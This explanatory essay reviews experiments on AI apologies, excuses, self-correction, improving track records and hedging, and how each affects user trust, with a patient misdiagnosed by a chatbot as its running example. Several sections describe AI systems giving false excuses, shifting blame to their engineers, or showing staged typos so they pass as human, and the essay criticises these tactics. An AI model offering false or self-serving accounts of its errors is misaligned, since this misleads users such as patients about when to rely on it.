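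An external excuse is harmless if it is true. If the AI really had seen no images of people in winter coats, saying so helps the user decide when to rely on it. But the experiments tested whether the excuse worked, and an excuse can work just as well when it is false.

A false excuse can harm a user by persuading her to keep following an AI she would otherwise have doubted. Suppose her own guesses are 10 kg too high, and the AI has just made a glaring error. She would normally reduce her weight of advice to 0.3, but a good excuse keeps it at 0.8. If the excuse is true and the AI's next estimate is only 4 kg too high, her final answer will be 5.2 kg too high instead of 8.2. If the real cause is a lasting fault and the next estimate is 30 kg too high, her answer will be 26 kg too high instead of 16.

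A false excuse also leads a patient to the wrong fix. A chatbot that misread a clear photograph of her rash might tell her that the picture was blurred. She would take another and probably trust the second diagnosis more than the first, although the chatbot had not changed.

According to OwnYourAI, the paper acknowledges that "deceitful" apologies raise ethical concerns but says they might be permissible where kindness matters more than strict honesty, such as when a navigation aid keeps users calm in a dangerous situation. That example is unfortunate given how the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, because people in danger may need calm but also need to know which instruments to ignore.

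Even an accurate excuse can mislead. "The information fed into the AI did not include similar images" implies that the tool is not to blame, because the data are external to it. But the developer chose those data, and the user has to infer that the developer might be to blame. An apology in which the AI accepts the blame can also mislead. "The tool does not yet support this" suggests that someone is working on it, which may be false.

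### Human-like and machine-like agents

An earlier experiment suggests that the better excuse depends on how human the machine seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Kim and Song had 193 people play an investment game with advice from an AI agent. Participants made 40 choices in five rounds of eight, so the researchers could follow trust as it grew, fell and recovered.

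Half of the participants had a human-like agent, which had a picture of a person as its icon and called itself "I". The others had a machine-like agent, which had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. After the advice went wrong, the agent apologised and either took full responsibility or took part of it and attributed the rest to an outside cause, such as abnormal conditions.

The human-like agent regained more trust when it took full responsibility, and the machine-like agent regained more when it blamed an outside cause. The machine-like agent's result matches that of the AI in the weight experiments, while the human-like agent's matches what Kim and colleagues found for people. Both agents were openly artificial, so a general belief that machines have fixed abilities does not easily explain the difference. A face and a pronoun may have been enough to suggest that the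 human-like agent could learn.

Each of the four groups had only about 48 people, and the experiment did not include a real human advisor. Still, the result limits how widely the lesson from the weight experiments applies. OwnYourAI recommends external excuses only for AI that does not imitate a person. A modern chatbot has no face, but it calls itself "I" and writes in full, friendly sentences, so it is closer to Kim and Song's human-like agent. If their result holds for chatbots, the chatbot advising the patient should take the blame after all.

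### A shopping assistant that owned its mistake

*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred voice assistants that accepted blame. In the study, 37 people ordered items through five simulated assistants, supposedly built by different teams. Each assistant confused two words that sound the same, so a participant who wanted a bow for her hair might find an archery bow in her cart. When she pointed this out, the assistant said "Let's try that again" and chose the right item.

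One assistant did not apologise. The other four did, either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or shifted it. In the serious apology that took the blame, the assistant explained that several items matched the keyword and that it sometimes had difficulty with words that sound alike. In the serious apology that shifted the blame, the assistant said that "the engineering team must have made an error" in an update the night before, and that the team updated it frequently. In the joking version of that apology, the assistant complained that it didn't always know what the engineers were doing "behind my back".

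Participants most liked the assistant that seriously blamed itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its likeability at 4.26, compared with 3.81 for the one that did not apologise, 3.60 for the one that seriously blamed the engineers and 3.49 for the one that jokingly blamed them. They also rated it as more intelligent (4.22) than the two that blamed the engineers (3.61 and 3.64).

Adding a joke to the apology lowered the assistant's ratings. An assistant that took the blame but joked that "we understand ones and zeros better" than English scored 3.68 for likeability and 3.78 for intelligence, both significantly lower than the scores of the assistant that took the blame without joking.

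The results for future use were less favourable to apologies. Participants were more willing to use the assistant that never apologised (3.81) than the one that seriously blamed its engineers (3.24). No other difference on this measure was significant, so taking the blame made an assistant more likeable but did not clearly make people more willing to use it than one that just fixed the order.

The sample was small, mostly female and aged 22 on average. Every participant also interacted with all five assistants, and hearing one take responsibility for its mistake may have made the next one's excuse more irritating. People normally use one assistant at a time, so the differences could be smaller outside the laboratory.

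### What could explain the conflict

The three sets of experiments disagree about blame, but they also differ in most other respects:

| | Weight estimates | Investment game | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | An AI tool | An agent made to look human or mechanical | A voice assistant that called itself "I" |
| Outside cause | Missing images | Abnormal conditions | The assistant's own engineers |
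| Main result concerns | Reliance | Trust | Liking and perceived intelligence |
| Better apology | Blaming the data | Taking the blame if human-like, shifting it if machine-like | Taking the blame |

How human the machine seemed could explain all three results. Mahmood and colleagues expected people to treat voice assistants as human-like, and their findings match Kim and Song's for the human-like agent. However, only Kim and Song varied how human the machine seemed, and the three outside causes were not equally good excuses.

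Blaming the engineering team differs from blaming abnormal market conditions, which nobody controls. The team made the product, and a customer may see no difference between an assistant and its makers. The assistant that blamed the team also said that the team often updates it, which gives the customer a reason to expect more errors. In Weiner's terms, the cause was external to the assistant but likely to recur. The assistant that took the blame named a narrow cause, so the customer could expect trouble with "bow" but not with "toothbrush". Participants may have been responding to the better explanation rather than to who took the blame.

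Researchers disagree on what counts as taking the blame. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a paper on online health consultations, gives an AI's use of inaccurate data as an example of an internal cause, but in the weight experiments, missing data was the external cause. If a chatbot told the patient "my training data had too few pictures of this infection", one research group could classify this as accepting responsibility and another as avoiding it. Studies that seem to contradict each other about internal and external blame may therefore have tested nearly the same statement.

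The choice of measure also matters. A customer can like an assistant for admitting a mistake and still check her cart more carefully next time. The weight experiments recorded how people used the next piece of advice, and for that decision the AI's ability matters more than its niceness. An apology that accepts blame could easily make people like the AI more but rely on it less, because it is evidence of both good manners and a fault.

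Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Normality*, propose that minor errors seem more normal when a conversational agent appears human, because people expect humans to make mistakes. Users then make less effort to find the cause and react less negatively. Two experiments generally supported this. If users aren't wondering why an error happened, it should matter less whom the agent blames. But a wrong diagnosis is not a minor error, and the patient will want to know the cause however human the chatbot seems.

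Robots have produced equally mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it did damage, so there is probably no general answer to whether machines should apologise.

### A financial adviser that explained a loss

An advisor can explain instead of apologising. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) tested this in South Korea with people who had invested in funds. In the first experiment, 189 participants read identical recommendations from either certified experts with over ten years' experience or an AI "robo-advisor". They trusted the AI slightly more (4.79 compared with 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 7), whereas Rieger and colleagues found that people trusted experts more than AI.

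The second experiment followed 294 people through three rounds of advice from a human or an AI. In the second round, some learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Some of them then read an explanation that cited a decline in biotech shares, global interest rates and the risk of concentrating investments, and advised them to diversify. Most of the explanation blamed external causes, though nobody in the experiment apologised.

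One bad recommendation lowered trust by roughly 0.95 points compared with continued good advice. The drop did not differ significantly between the human and the AI, which agrees with Rieger's results. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, likewise found no differences between human and robot partners when they explained a failure. Han and Ko nevertheless conclude that trust in AI is especially sensitive to errors. Their own comparison does not support this, although with about 50 people in each group it could have missed a moderate difference.

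They also conclude that the explanation repaired trust. The averages make this doubtful:

| | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error with an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error without an explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

People who received no explanation ended up trusting the advisor as much as those who did. Before publication, one reviewer of Han and Ko's paper objected that trust had recovered in every group and that the explanation might not have mattered.

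The evidence that the explanation helped is that trust rose more between the second and third rounds among people who read it than among those who didn't. But the two groups started and finished with almost the same level of trust, so the larger rise must come mainly from lower ratings in the second round. Participants gave those ratings before the explanation appeared, so the group about to read it had apparently already lost more trust, perhaps by chance.

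Trust also rose among people who had seen no error, so something other than repair, such as growing familiarity with the task, was raising the ratings. As in Rieger's experiments, another round of advice seems to have restored trust without anyone having to account for the failure.

There is one hint that explanations work differently for human and machine advisors. The explanation's effect on people's intention to keep relying on the advisor differed between the two, and the difference just reached statistical significance. Han and Ko did not predict this result or discuss its direction, and it was one of many effects they tested, so it could be a fluke.

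### Apology or explanation

*Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) directly compares apologies with explanations. In the study, 357 people used a customer-service chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all, and then tried one of four repairs or none.

In two of the repairs, the chatbot imitated a person, apologising in one and asking the customer to point out the error in the other. The remaining two were more mechanical. In one, the chatbot offered alternative interpretations as buttons to click. In the other, it showed which details had influenced its answer. For example, an illustration in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* has a score of +0.78 beside the word "jeans" and −0.13 beside "cap".

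The apology and both mechanical repairs raised trust compared with no repair, but asking the customer to find the error did not. Overall, the human-like and mechanical repairs worked about equally well. The machine's apology worked here, unlike the plain apology in the weight experiments. The stakes may explain the difference, since misreading an order for jeans reveals little about a chatbot's judgment, and an apology may be enough for such a small mistake.

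In a later experiment with 261 people, Konopka and Wiesche also recorded whether participants kept using the chatbot. TU Dortmund reports that the two kinds of repair again restored trust to a similar degree, but that significantly more people kept using the chatbot after the mechanical repairs. As before, the kind of repair affected what people did but not how they rated the chatbot.

Explanation may not be the only cause of this, since the buttons' convenience may also have kept people in the conversation. A customer who sees three buttons can click the one she meant and finish her order, whereas one who reads "I apologize for my mistake" has to start again. Continued use is also not always a good sign. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining an aid's errors made students rely on it more, whether or not that reliance was warranted.

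When people compare apologies side by side, they also tend to prefer ones that explain the error. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people pairs of chatbot replies, each with an error, an apology and a correction. Rote apologies said little more than sorry, explanatory ones gave a cause, and empathic ones acknowledged how the error might have made the user feel.

People generally preferred the explanatory apology. But they preferred the empathic apology when the chatbot's answer had been biased, and had no clear preference when it had made something up. A biased answer can insult someone, and a technical account of training data does not address the insult. Perhaps no apology seemed adequate for an invented fact, because it is hard to believe a chatbot's explanation of why it has just made something up.

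The people who stated these preferences were comparing sentences and had not relied on the wrong answers. A patient who has spent two days treating an infection as an allergy may care less about tone and more about whether the new diagnosis is right.

In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants followed a chatbot's instructions to build LEGO cars. They trusted it more when it openly communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and communicating them early tended to work better. The paper treats this as a sign that communicating failure helps people calibrate their trust, but an increase in trust improves calibration only if people trusted the chatbot too little before.

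Apologies also become less effective after repeated failures. The University of Michigan's *Robot* describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored trust. This seems sensible, because by then people have seen that the robot is unreliable, and nothing it says can change that. A company could make its chatbot's apologies more convincing, but users will eventually judge the chatbot by how often it makes mistakes.

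### Whether a chatbot can apologise at all

All of these experiments treat an apology as a message with effects. Some philosophers object that a chatbot's apology is empty, whatever its effects.

Their argument starts from what a serious apology involves. A doctor who apologises for a misdiagnosis acknowledges what she did, accepts that it was her fault, regrets it and commits to doing better. To do this, she must mean what she says, and others must be able to hold her to it. If she repeats the error, the patient can reproach her for breaking her word.

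On this view, a chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because people write it in similar situations. It feels no regret, and nobody can hold it to a promise. Its sentence has the form of an apology, like the recorded message that apologises to callers on hold. Callers know that the recording commits nobody to anything. The chatbot's apology is more misleading because it is fluent and fits the user's complaint, so it looks more like a real apology.

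People seem to share some of this doubt. Mahmood and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and others in which customers found an attempt to put things right more sincere, and so more satisfying, when it came from a human employee than when it came from a service robot.

In *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, Kureha (2023) sets out an argument that such apologies may harm society by leading people to place responsibility where it does not belong. A patient who accepts a chatbot's apology may feel that someone has answered for the error, even though the people who could have prevented it, by testing the chatbot on more rashes or by telling users to see a doctor, have said nothing.

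Konopka and Wiesche found that apologies from machines sometimes restore trust, but a false excuse can do that too. If people regain trust because they take the apology for a commitment that nobody has made, the apology works by misleading them.

The regret and promises in an apology may require a responsible agent, but admitting an error and accurately explaining its cause do not. If a chatbot tells a patient, "My earlier answer was wrong. This looks like an infection," that statement is true or false whether or not the chatbot feels anything. The patient needs the information even if the chatbot cannot be sorry.

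The missing commitment can come from the chatbot's developer. The machine that prints a hospital's letter of apology feels no remorse, but the letter still means something because the hospital will act on it, for example by reviewing the case or paying for further treatment. A chatbot could deliver an apology in the same way if its developer had agreed to answer for errors of that kind. Without that agreement, "I promise to do better" would be as empty as the objection claims.

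This reply justifies only part of what chatbots commonly say when they apologise. It supports a plain correction with a true cause and a statement of what the company will do, but not expressions of remorse or a pledge the chatbot cannot keep. For most factual errors, people might not miss the remorse or the pledge, since they generally prefer explanations. Biased answers are harder, because Ashktorab's participants wanted the apology to recognise the hurt. An explanation will not satisfy them, and the chatbot has no regret to offer, so if anyone owes them an apology, the company does.

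## Machines that correct themselves or learn from mistakes

A chatbot that cannot regret an error can still correct its answer, but the fault that caused the error may remain. Similarly, a doctor who phones a patient to say that a rash is an infection has corrected one diagnosis, but she will recognise the next such rash only if she also learns from the case. Researchers have mostly studied correction and learning separately in machines. Some had a chatbot take back a false statement, while others showed people a machine that became more accurate.

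### A false claim about spinach

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's mistake. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people online to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and said its favourite cuisine was Italian. Partway through, Drew made a false claim about health, drawn from two common misconceptions: that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed.

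After some more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, from a web page or from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry. The correcting chatbot repeated the claim, asked participants for their reasoning, presented evidence against the claim and invited them to reflect. Participants then rated Drew on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Drew corrected itself | Dr. Kerry corrected Drew | A web page corrected Drew |
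|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in belief in the false claim | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| Drew's trustworthiness | 5.59 | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Drew's expertise | 5.52 | 4.72 | 4.78 |

The three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But participants rated Drew 0.7 to 0.8 points higher on trustworthiness and expertise when it had corrected itself, and these differences were statistically significant.

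Many participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check its own statements "makes him appear more honest". Another thought that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". People who heard about the error from someone else could be much harsher, and one decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

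Like the science blogger, Drew made a better impression when it pointed out its own mistake than when someone else did. Correcting itself also made Drew seem more expert, which was not true of the blogger. Some of this advantage in expertise may have come from saying something correct rather than from admitting the error, because Drew's correction was also a short, well-argued lesson about iron or sleep. Only the self-correction group heard that lesson from Drew. In the other groups, Drew's one notable statement about health was false.

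### The missing baseline

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment can't establish this, because participants rated Drew only after the correction. It also lacked a group whose Drew made no mistake and a group that never learned of the mistake.

If people would have rated an error-free Drew 5.6 for trustworthiness, correcting itself did not lower Drew's rating, and outside correction lowered it by 0.8 points. If they would have rated it 6.4, self-correction lowered the rating by 0.8 points and outside correction by 1.6. The ratings in the table fit both cases. Sen and Lee mention that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their trust.

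People who never learned that Drew was wrong might have trusted it most, which matters to a company deciding whether its chatbot should admit errors. Sen and Lee cite research on the news media in which retractions made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust. Even if Drew's admission also lowered trust, it helped the participants, whose belief in a false claim about their health fell by almost 3 points on a 7-point scale.

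The experiment had no human advisor either, so it can't show whether a person who corrected herself would have gained more or less than Drew did.

The statistical tests also seem to include only about 102 of the 120 participants, judging by their degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people analysed. The reported correlations suggest that about 33, 33 and 36 people remained in groups that began with 40 each. The losses were fairly even, but if the people missing from the self-correction group were mostly those who disliked Drew, their absence would have raised that group's ratings.

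Sen and Lee also argue that designers should build a social bond between chatbot and user because it makes later corrections more effective. When Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The other two groups showed almost no such relationship. The correlation was significantly stronger than in Dr. Kerry's group (p = 0.045), but by the same calculation, the difference from the web-page group could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

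On average, Drew's own corrections changed beliefs no more than a web page did, whatever effect the bond had on some individuals. A bond could also make the original error more convincing. One participant in the web-page group thought Drew had seemed credible only because "he was so pleasant".

### Fixing a typo

*Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) did include the missing comparisons, but for a much more trivial kind of error. In one experiment, 518 people chatted with an agent that asked them personal questions, such as their date of birth. The agent was a simple program, but participants didn't know whether it was a person or a machine. One version mistyped "help" as "helo" and then corrected it, another left the typo alone, and a third made no typo.

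Participants rated how human the agent seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it 4.07 when it corrected its typos, 3.50 when it didn't and 3.45 when it made none. Typos therefore made almost no difference unless the agent fixed them. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that fixing a mistake makes the agent seem attentive and concerned about how others see it.

In another experiment, 386 participants watched an agent called Angela greet a phone company's customer. The researchers told some participants that Angela was an AI-powered chatbot and others that she was a new employee, and left the rest to guess. Angela either made no typo or wrote "esle" and corrected it to "else".

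Participants expected more help from Angela when she had made and fixed a typo than when she had made none (4.59 versus 4.10 out of 7). This increase did not differ significantly between the chatbot, the employee and the unidentified agent. Correcting the mistake therefore seemed to help the agent whether people knew it was a machine or a person. The result fits the view that people treat computers as social actors better than it fits the expectation-violation view.

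There was one difference. Fixing the typo raised the employee's humanness rating by 1.5 points and the chatbot's by only 0.7.

Bluvstein and colleagues had about 64 people in each combination of agent and typo, so they could have missed a moderate difference in helpfulness. The benefit of correcting a typo was also inconsistent. In an experiment with 385 people who talked to the agent themselves, the agent's average helpfulness rating was only 4.91 with the corrected typo, compared with 4.70, a difference that could be due to chance.

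Typos are also a poor model of a wrong diagnosis, because everyone makes them and they reveal very little about what the writer knows. A patient who warmed to a chatbot because it corrected a typo would have learned nothing about its ability to identify a rash. Bluvstein and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect information might have a different effect from typos.

A chatbot doesn't type on a keyboard, so a company that wanted this benefit would have to add the typos deliberately. Bluvstein and colleagues warn that knowing about the benefit could tempt companies to pass off a chatbot as a person.

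### When an AI corrects a person

Drew fared worse when someone else pointed out its mistake, but a human advisor in a similar position did not. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human academic advisor. (Two other groups, also cited as Kim and colleagues, studied the tax accountant and the hedging search engine.) The advisor and an AI assistant appeared in a series of scripted screenshots.

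For about half the participants, the student chose a course that broke the rules and the advisor at first missed the problem. In one version, the advisor worked alone and found the mistake by checking a rule book. In another, the advisor asked an AI assistant to check the choice. In a third, the AI monitored the conversation and flagged the mistake automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

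These are the participants' average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Who found the mistake | Would use the advisor again: no mistake | Would use the advisor again: mistake | Advisor's expertise: no mistake | Advisor's expertise: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor, working alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 6.38 | 5.37 |
| AI, at the advisor's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | 6.13 | 5.20 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 6.01 | 5.45 |

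The mistake reduced trust in the advisor on every measure, including integrity, even though it did no harm. Participants' trust in the AI assistant did not differ significantly between when it had just caught a mistake and when it had found none.

Unlike Sen and Lee's experiment, this one has an error-free comparison, and it shows that self-correction can hurt a human advisor. Advisors who found and fixed their own mistake scored almost 2 points lower on willingness to return than advisors who made none. Self-correction didn't do better than outside correction either. The drop was smallest, at 0.6 points, when the AI had flagged the mistake by itself, although the differences between the three drops could have been due to chance.

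Drew is a machine and the academic advisor is a person, but their cases also differ in other ways. Drew's false claim went uncorrected until after another round of small talk, whereas the AI caught the advisor's oversight at once. Drew also had no part in the correction, which came from outside, while the advisor was working with software from the same service. If software catches the advisor's mistakes, the next one is less likely to cause trouble, so a student may worry about it less.

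Kim and colleagues suggest that the AI may have earned no credit because people thought of it as a procedure, like a spell-checker, rather than as an advisor with judgment. They add that participants never saw the AI fail or explain its reasoning and so had little basis for judging it. Each of the six groups had only 22 to 29 people, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

If the same happened in a clinic, patients would blame the doctor for a wrong first answer and give the diagnostic software no credit for catching it. Doctors might then prefer software that corrects them where patients can't see it. Kim and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which a person corrects an AI advisor.

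### Algorithms with an improving record

Correcting an answer shows that an advisor noticed a mistake, but not that it will avoid the next one. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people thought humans were far better than a statistical model at learning from mistakes. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether changing this belief would make people trust algorithms more.

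Researchers first showed 200 people identical track records for a psychologist and an algorithm that evaluated personality, each right 80% of the time. On scales from 1 to 7, people trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 versus 4.62) and thought the psychologist was much more able to learn from mistakes (5.77 versus 4.48).

In the next study, half of the 400 participants saw that flat figure of 80%. The other half saw a record that improved from 60% correct in the first 3 months to 70% in the first 6 months and 80% in the first year. Trust in the algorithm was 4.48 with the flat record and 5.00 with the improving one, which closed the gap with the psychologist. Trust in the psychologist was almost the same with either record (4.96 and 4.97), presumably because people already assumed that a psychologist would learn.

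But the two records did not describe equally good advisors. The figures seem to be running totals. If the number of cases was steady, an advisor that was 60% correct after 3 months and 70% correct after 6 must have been right 80% of the time in months 4 to 6. To reach 80% for the year, it must then have been right 90% of the time in the second half. A reader who worked this out would expect future accuracy of 90% from the improving algorithm and 80% from the other, so she would have good reason to trust the improving one more.

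A later study with 800 people avoids this problem. Participants said whether they would rather have an art curator or an algorithm choose a picture for them. In one version of the algorithm's record, 65% of its choices had sold over two years. In the other, 55% had sold two years ago, 60% last year and 65% so far this year, which is no better at the end and worse overall. On a scale from 0 (the curator) to 100 (the algorithm), the improving record still raised the average from 41 to 48, which slightly favors the curator.

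Reich and colleagues also found that disclosing errors could make people more willing to use an algorithm. They asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist's personality evaluation and an algorithm's, without saying how accurate the psychologist was. When the algorithm's accuracy wasn't given either, 27% chose the algorithm. When people were told it was wrong 20% of the time, 51% did, and when they were shown it improving to that level, 66% did. A 20% error rate meant the algorithm was right 80% of the time, and many people had apparently assumed it was less accurate than that. The expectation-violation view would predict the opposite for people who take machines to be nearly perfect.

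People may be more willing to rely on a machine that is described as learning, even without evidence that it learns. In another study, Reich and colleagues let 200 participants rely on either their own estimate of a painting's quality or a machine's. The share who chose the machine was 44% when it was called an "algorithm" and 67% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". Nobody saw the machine's track record or read an explanation of the term. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar "learning" label on financial and healthcare tasks in five studies with 1,167 people, and concluded that people are willing to use algorithms that carry it.

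### Watching software get better

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) let people watch an advisor make errors, whereas participants in Reich's studies only read about them. Crowdworkers played the manager of a call centre and estimated how many calls would come in on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate that determined their bonus, with advice from either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software".

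Some participants practised alone and saw the advisor's estimates only in the final round. Others saw its estimates throughout, along with the true numbers. Some of these had a steady advisor, whose errors stayed at around 5.5%. The rest had an improving one, whose errors started at 12% and shrank to about 4.5%, the same as the steady advisor's in the last practice round. The improving advisor's average error was higher, at 6.3%, because of its poor start.

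The table shows the average weight of advice in the final round, for the 452 people who remained after exclusions:

| | Industry Expert | Prediction Software |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen before | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Seen making steady errors | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Seen improving | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing steady errors nearly halved the software's influence but did not reduce the expert's, although both had given identical estimates. This agrees with Prahl and Van Swol's result and supports the expectation-violation view. The difference between the expert and the software after steady errors narrowly missed statistical significance, but the effect of seeing errors differed significantly between the two.

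Improvement restored most of the software's influence but had no effect on the expert's. Reich and colleagues found the same pattern with written records. Berger's result is harder to explain by accuracy alone, because the improving software had been worse overall and no better in the last practice round, so people seem to have given it credit for improving.

It is less clear whether participants were right to do so. Berger and colleagues had made the advisor about as accurate as people working alone in an earlier test. When two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is best to average them, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard, participants relied too much on software they had never seen (0.75), slightly too little on software with steady errors (0.40) and slightly too much on software that improved (0.64). Seeing the software err therefore brought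 their reliance closer to the right level, but seeing it improve raised their reliance above that level again.

Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Pareek and colleagues in which people who were shown that a system had improved after an error trusted it more than they had before the error. Apologies and promises rarely raise trust that much, as with the robot that failed three times.

### The same error from "AI" and from an "algorithm"

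Many people already think of AI as something that learns, so calling a system "AI" may affect how they react to its mistakes. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) asked participants to forecast students' grades over 12 rounds with a computer's help. The computer's forecasts were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when it was off by more than 20%. All participants received the same forecasts, but half read that they came from an "AI" system and half that they came from an "algorithmic" system.

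After the error, participants who thought the system was AI rated their confidence in its forecasts at 67% on average, compared with 57% for those who thought it was an algorithm (286 participants in total). Participants also thought the algorithm was more likely to repeat such an error, by 1.1 points on a 7-point scale, but saw no difference in how much control the two systems had over the error's cause. In Weiner's terms, the names changed how stable the fault seemed, and people who thought it was stable were less satisfied with the system.

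Besides giving the two systems different names, Candrian and Scherer described the AI as self-learning and the algorithm as following fixed rules, and they acknowledge that people may have responded to these descriptions. Reich's painting study suggests that a name alone can change how people respond, but the name in that study contained the word "learning".

The gap in the first study might also have arisen because people trusted AI more from the start. Two later studies, in which 657 and 561 people forecast financial prices, ruled this out by adjusting for each person's trust just before the error. The gap remained but was smaller, at about 4 or 5 points on the 100-point scale. It was clear for share prices (66 compared with 59) but not for cryptocurrencies (68 compared with 65). Candrian and Scherer think people excuse errors on harder tasks, but the gap did not differ significantly between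 the two kinds of forecast.

In the last study, half the participants also received an explanation of why the error had happened. The explanation made no difference to trust immediately afterwards, but over the following rounds, trust in the algorithm recovered faster among people who had read it. Trust in the AI recovered at the same rate with or without it. If people already think an AI's fault is temporary, an explanation adds less. This could be one reason explanations help in some experiments and not others.

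Rieger and colleagues, however, found no sign that people forgave an AI more easily than a program with a fixed algorithm, although they may have put less emphasis on the AI's ability to learn. Candrian and Scherer included no human advisor, so they can't show whether calling a system "AI" makes people as forgiving of it as they would be of a person.

Neither system in these experiments learned anything. Since the forecasts were nearly perfect in 11 of 12 rounds, the people who kept more trust in the "AI" probably judged it more accurately. But someone could just as easily apply the description to a system that kept making the same mistake. Candrian and Scherer warn against companies describing simple rule-based software as AI, which critics call "AI washing".

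### Why a fixable fault makes an admission safer

An admission of error is about the past, but a listener decides whether to rely on an advisor based on what she expects next. Suppose a chatbot has diagnosed 50 rashes and got 5 wrong, each time mistaking an infection for an allergy. If the fault is permanent, a patient should expect the chatbot to be right about 90% of the time. If the developer has fixed the fault, she can disregard those 5 errors and could reasonably expect better than 90%. Saying "I was wrong earlier" therefore reduces trust in the chatbot if the fault remains, but may reduce it only slightly, or even increase it, if the fault has been fixed.

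People seem to apply this reasoning to human experts without much prompting, though not unconditionally. Reich and Maglio found that consumers trusted product reviewers more when the reviewers admitted to having once made a bad purchase. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, this held only when the mistake concerned a similar product. Someone who once bought the wrong headphones has learned something about headphones, but not about blenders. Altenmüller and colleagues found that researchers who promised to reform their methods also gained more trust than those who only criticised their old work.

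People doubt that machines learn, which puts machines at a disadvantage from the start. This doubt would explain why an improving record helped software in Berger's and Reich's experiments but did little for human advisors.

This account of admissions is still an inference, because the machines that improved in these experiments never admitted an error, and Drew admitted one but showed no improvement. A direct test would vary whether a chatbot admits its error or stays silent and whether it then improves, and would include a human advisor in the same four conditions. If the account is right, the admission should help the chatbot mainly when people can see it improve, and the human expert should need less evidence of improvement.

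People can easily skip that evidence. Several of Drew's participants took the correction as proof that the chatbot learned from its mistakes, though Sen and Lee had planned both the error and the correction. Drew did raise the error unprompted, unlike a chatbot that changes its answer because a user objects. But a correction in one conversation shows only that the chatbot produced a better answer there. The patient could find out more by sending the same photograph of her rash in a new conversation. If the chatbot calls it an allergy again, the earlier correction changed her diagnosis without fixing the fault that caused the error.

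## Whether an AI's admissions are good evidence

Sending the photograph again tests only one correction. To judge how much weight to give a chatbot's admissions in general, the patient would need to know how often it hedges when it is wrong and how often when it is right. The admissions can be good evidence without being sincere, just as a smoke alarm going off is good evidence of a fire if it rarely goes off without one.

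### What a hedge is worth

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Not hedged | 72 | 8 | 90% |

Without the hedges, a user could only say that any answer had an 80% chance of being right. If the chatbot hedged just as often but at random, on average 16 of its 20 hedged answers and 64 of its 80 plain answers would be right. Both rates are 80%, so the hedges wouldn't help the user judge which answers were more likely to be right.

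Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the hedge. The first chatbot is one-sixth as likely to hedge on a right answer as on a wrong one, so the odds after a hedge are 4 to 6, or a 40% chance.

This calculation depends only on the ratio between the two hedging rates. A chatbot that hedged on 6% of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones would give equally informative hedges. But it would hedge so rarely that only 81% of its unhedged answers would be right, and users who relied on those answers could be badly misled.

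A plain answer is also less reliable on a hard subject. Suppose the first chatbot hedged the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones as before, but on questions it got right only half the time. Its plain answers would then be right 69% of the time and its hedged ones 14%.

### How often current models guess

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of how often models guess when they don't know the answer. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and only an expert should know the answers. Each question has a short, exact answer. Models can't look anything up, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

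The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

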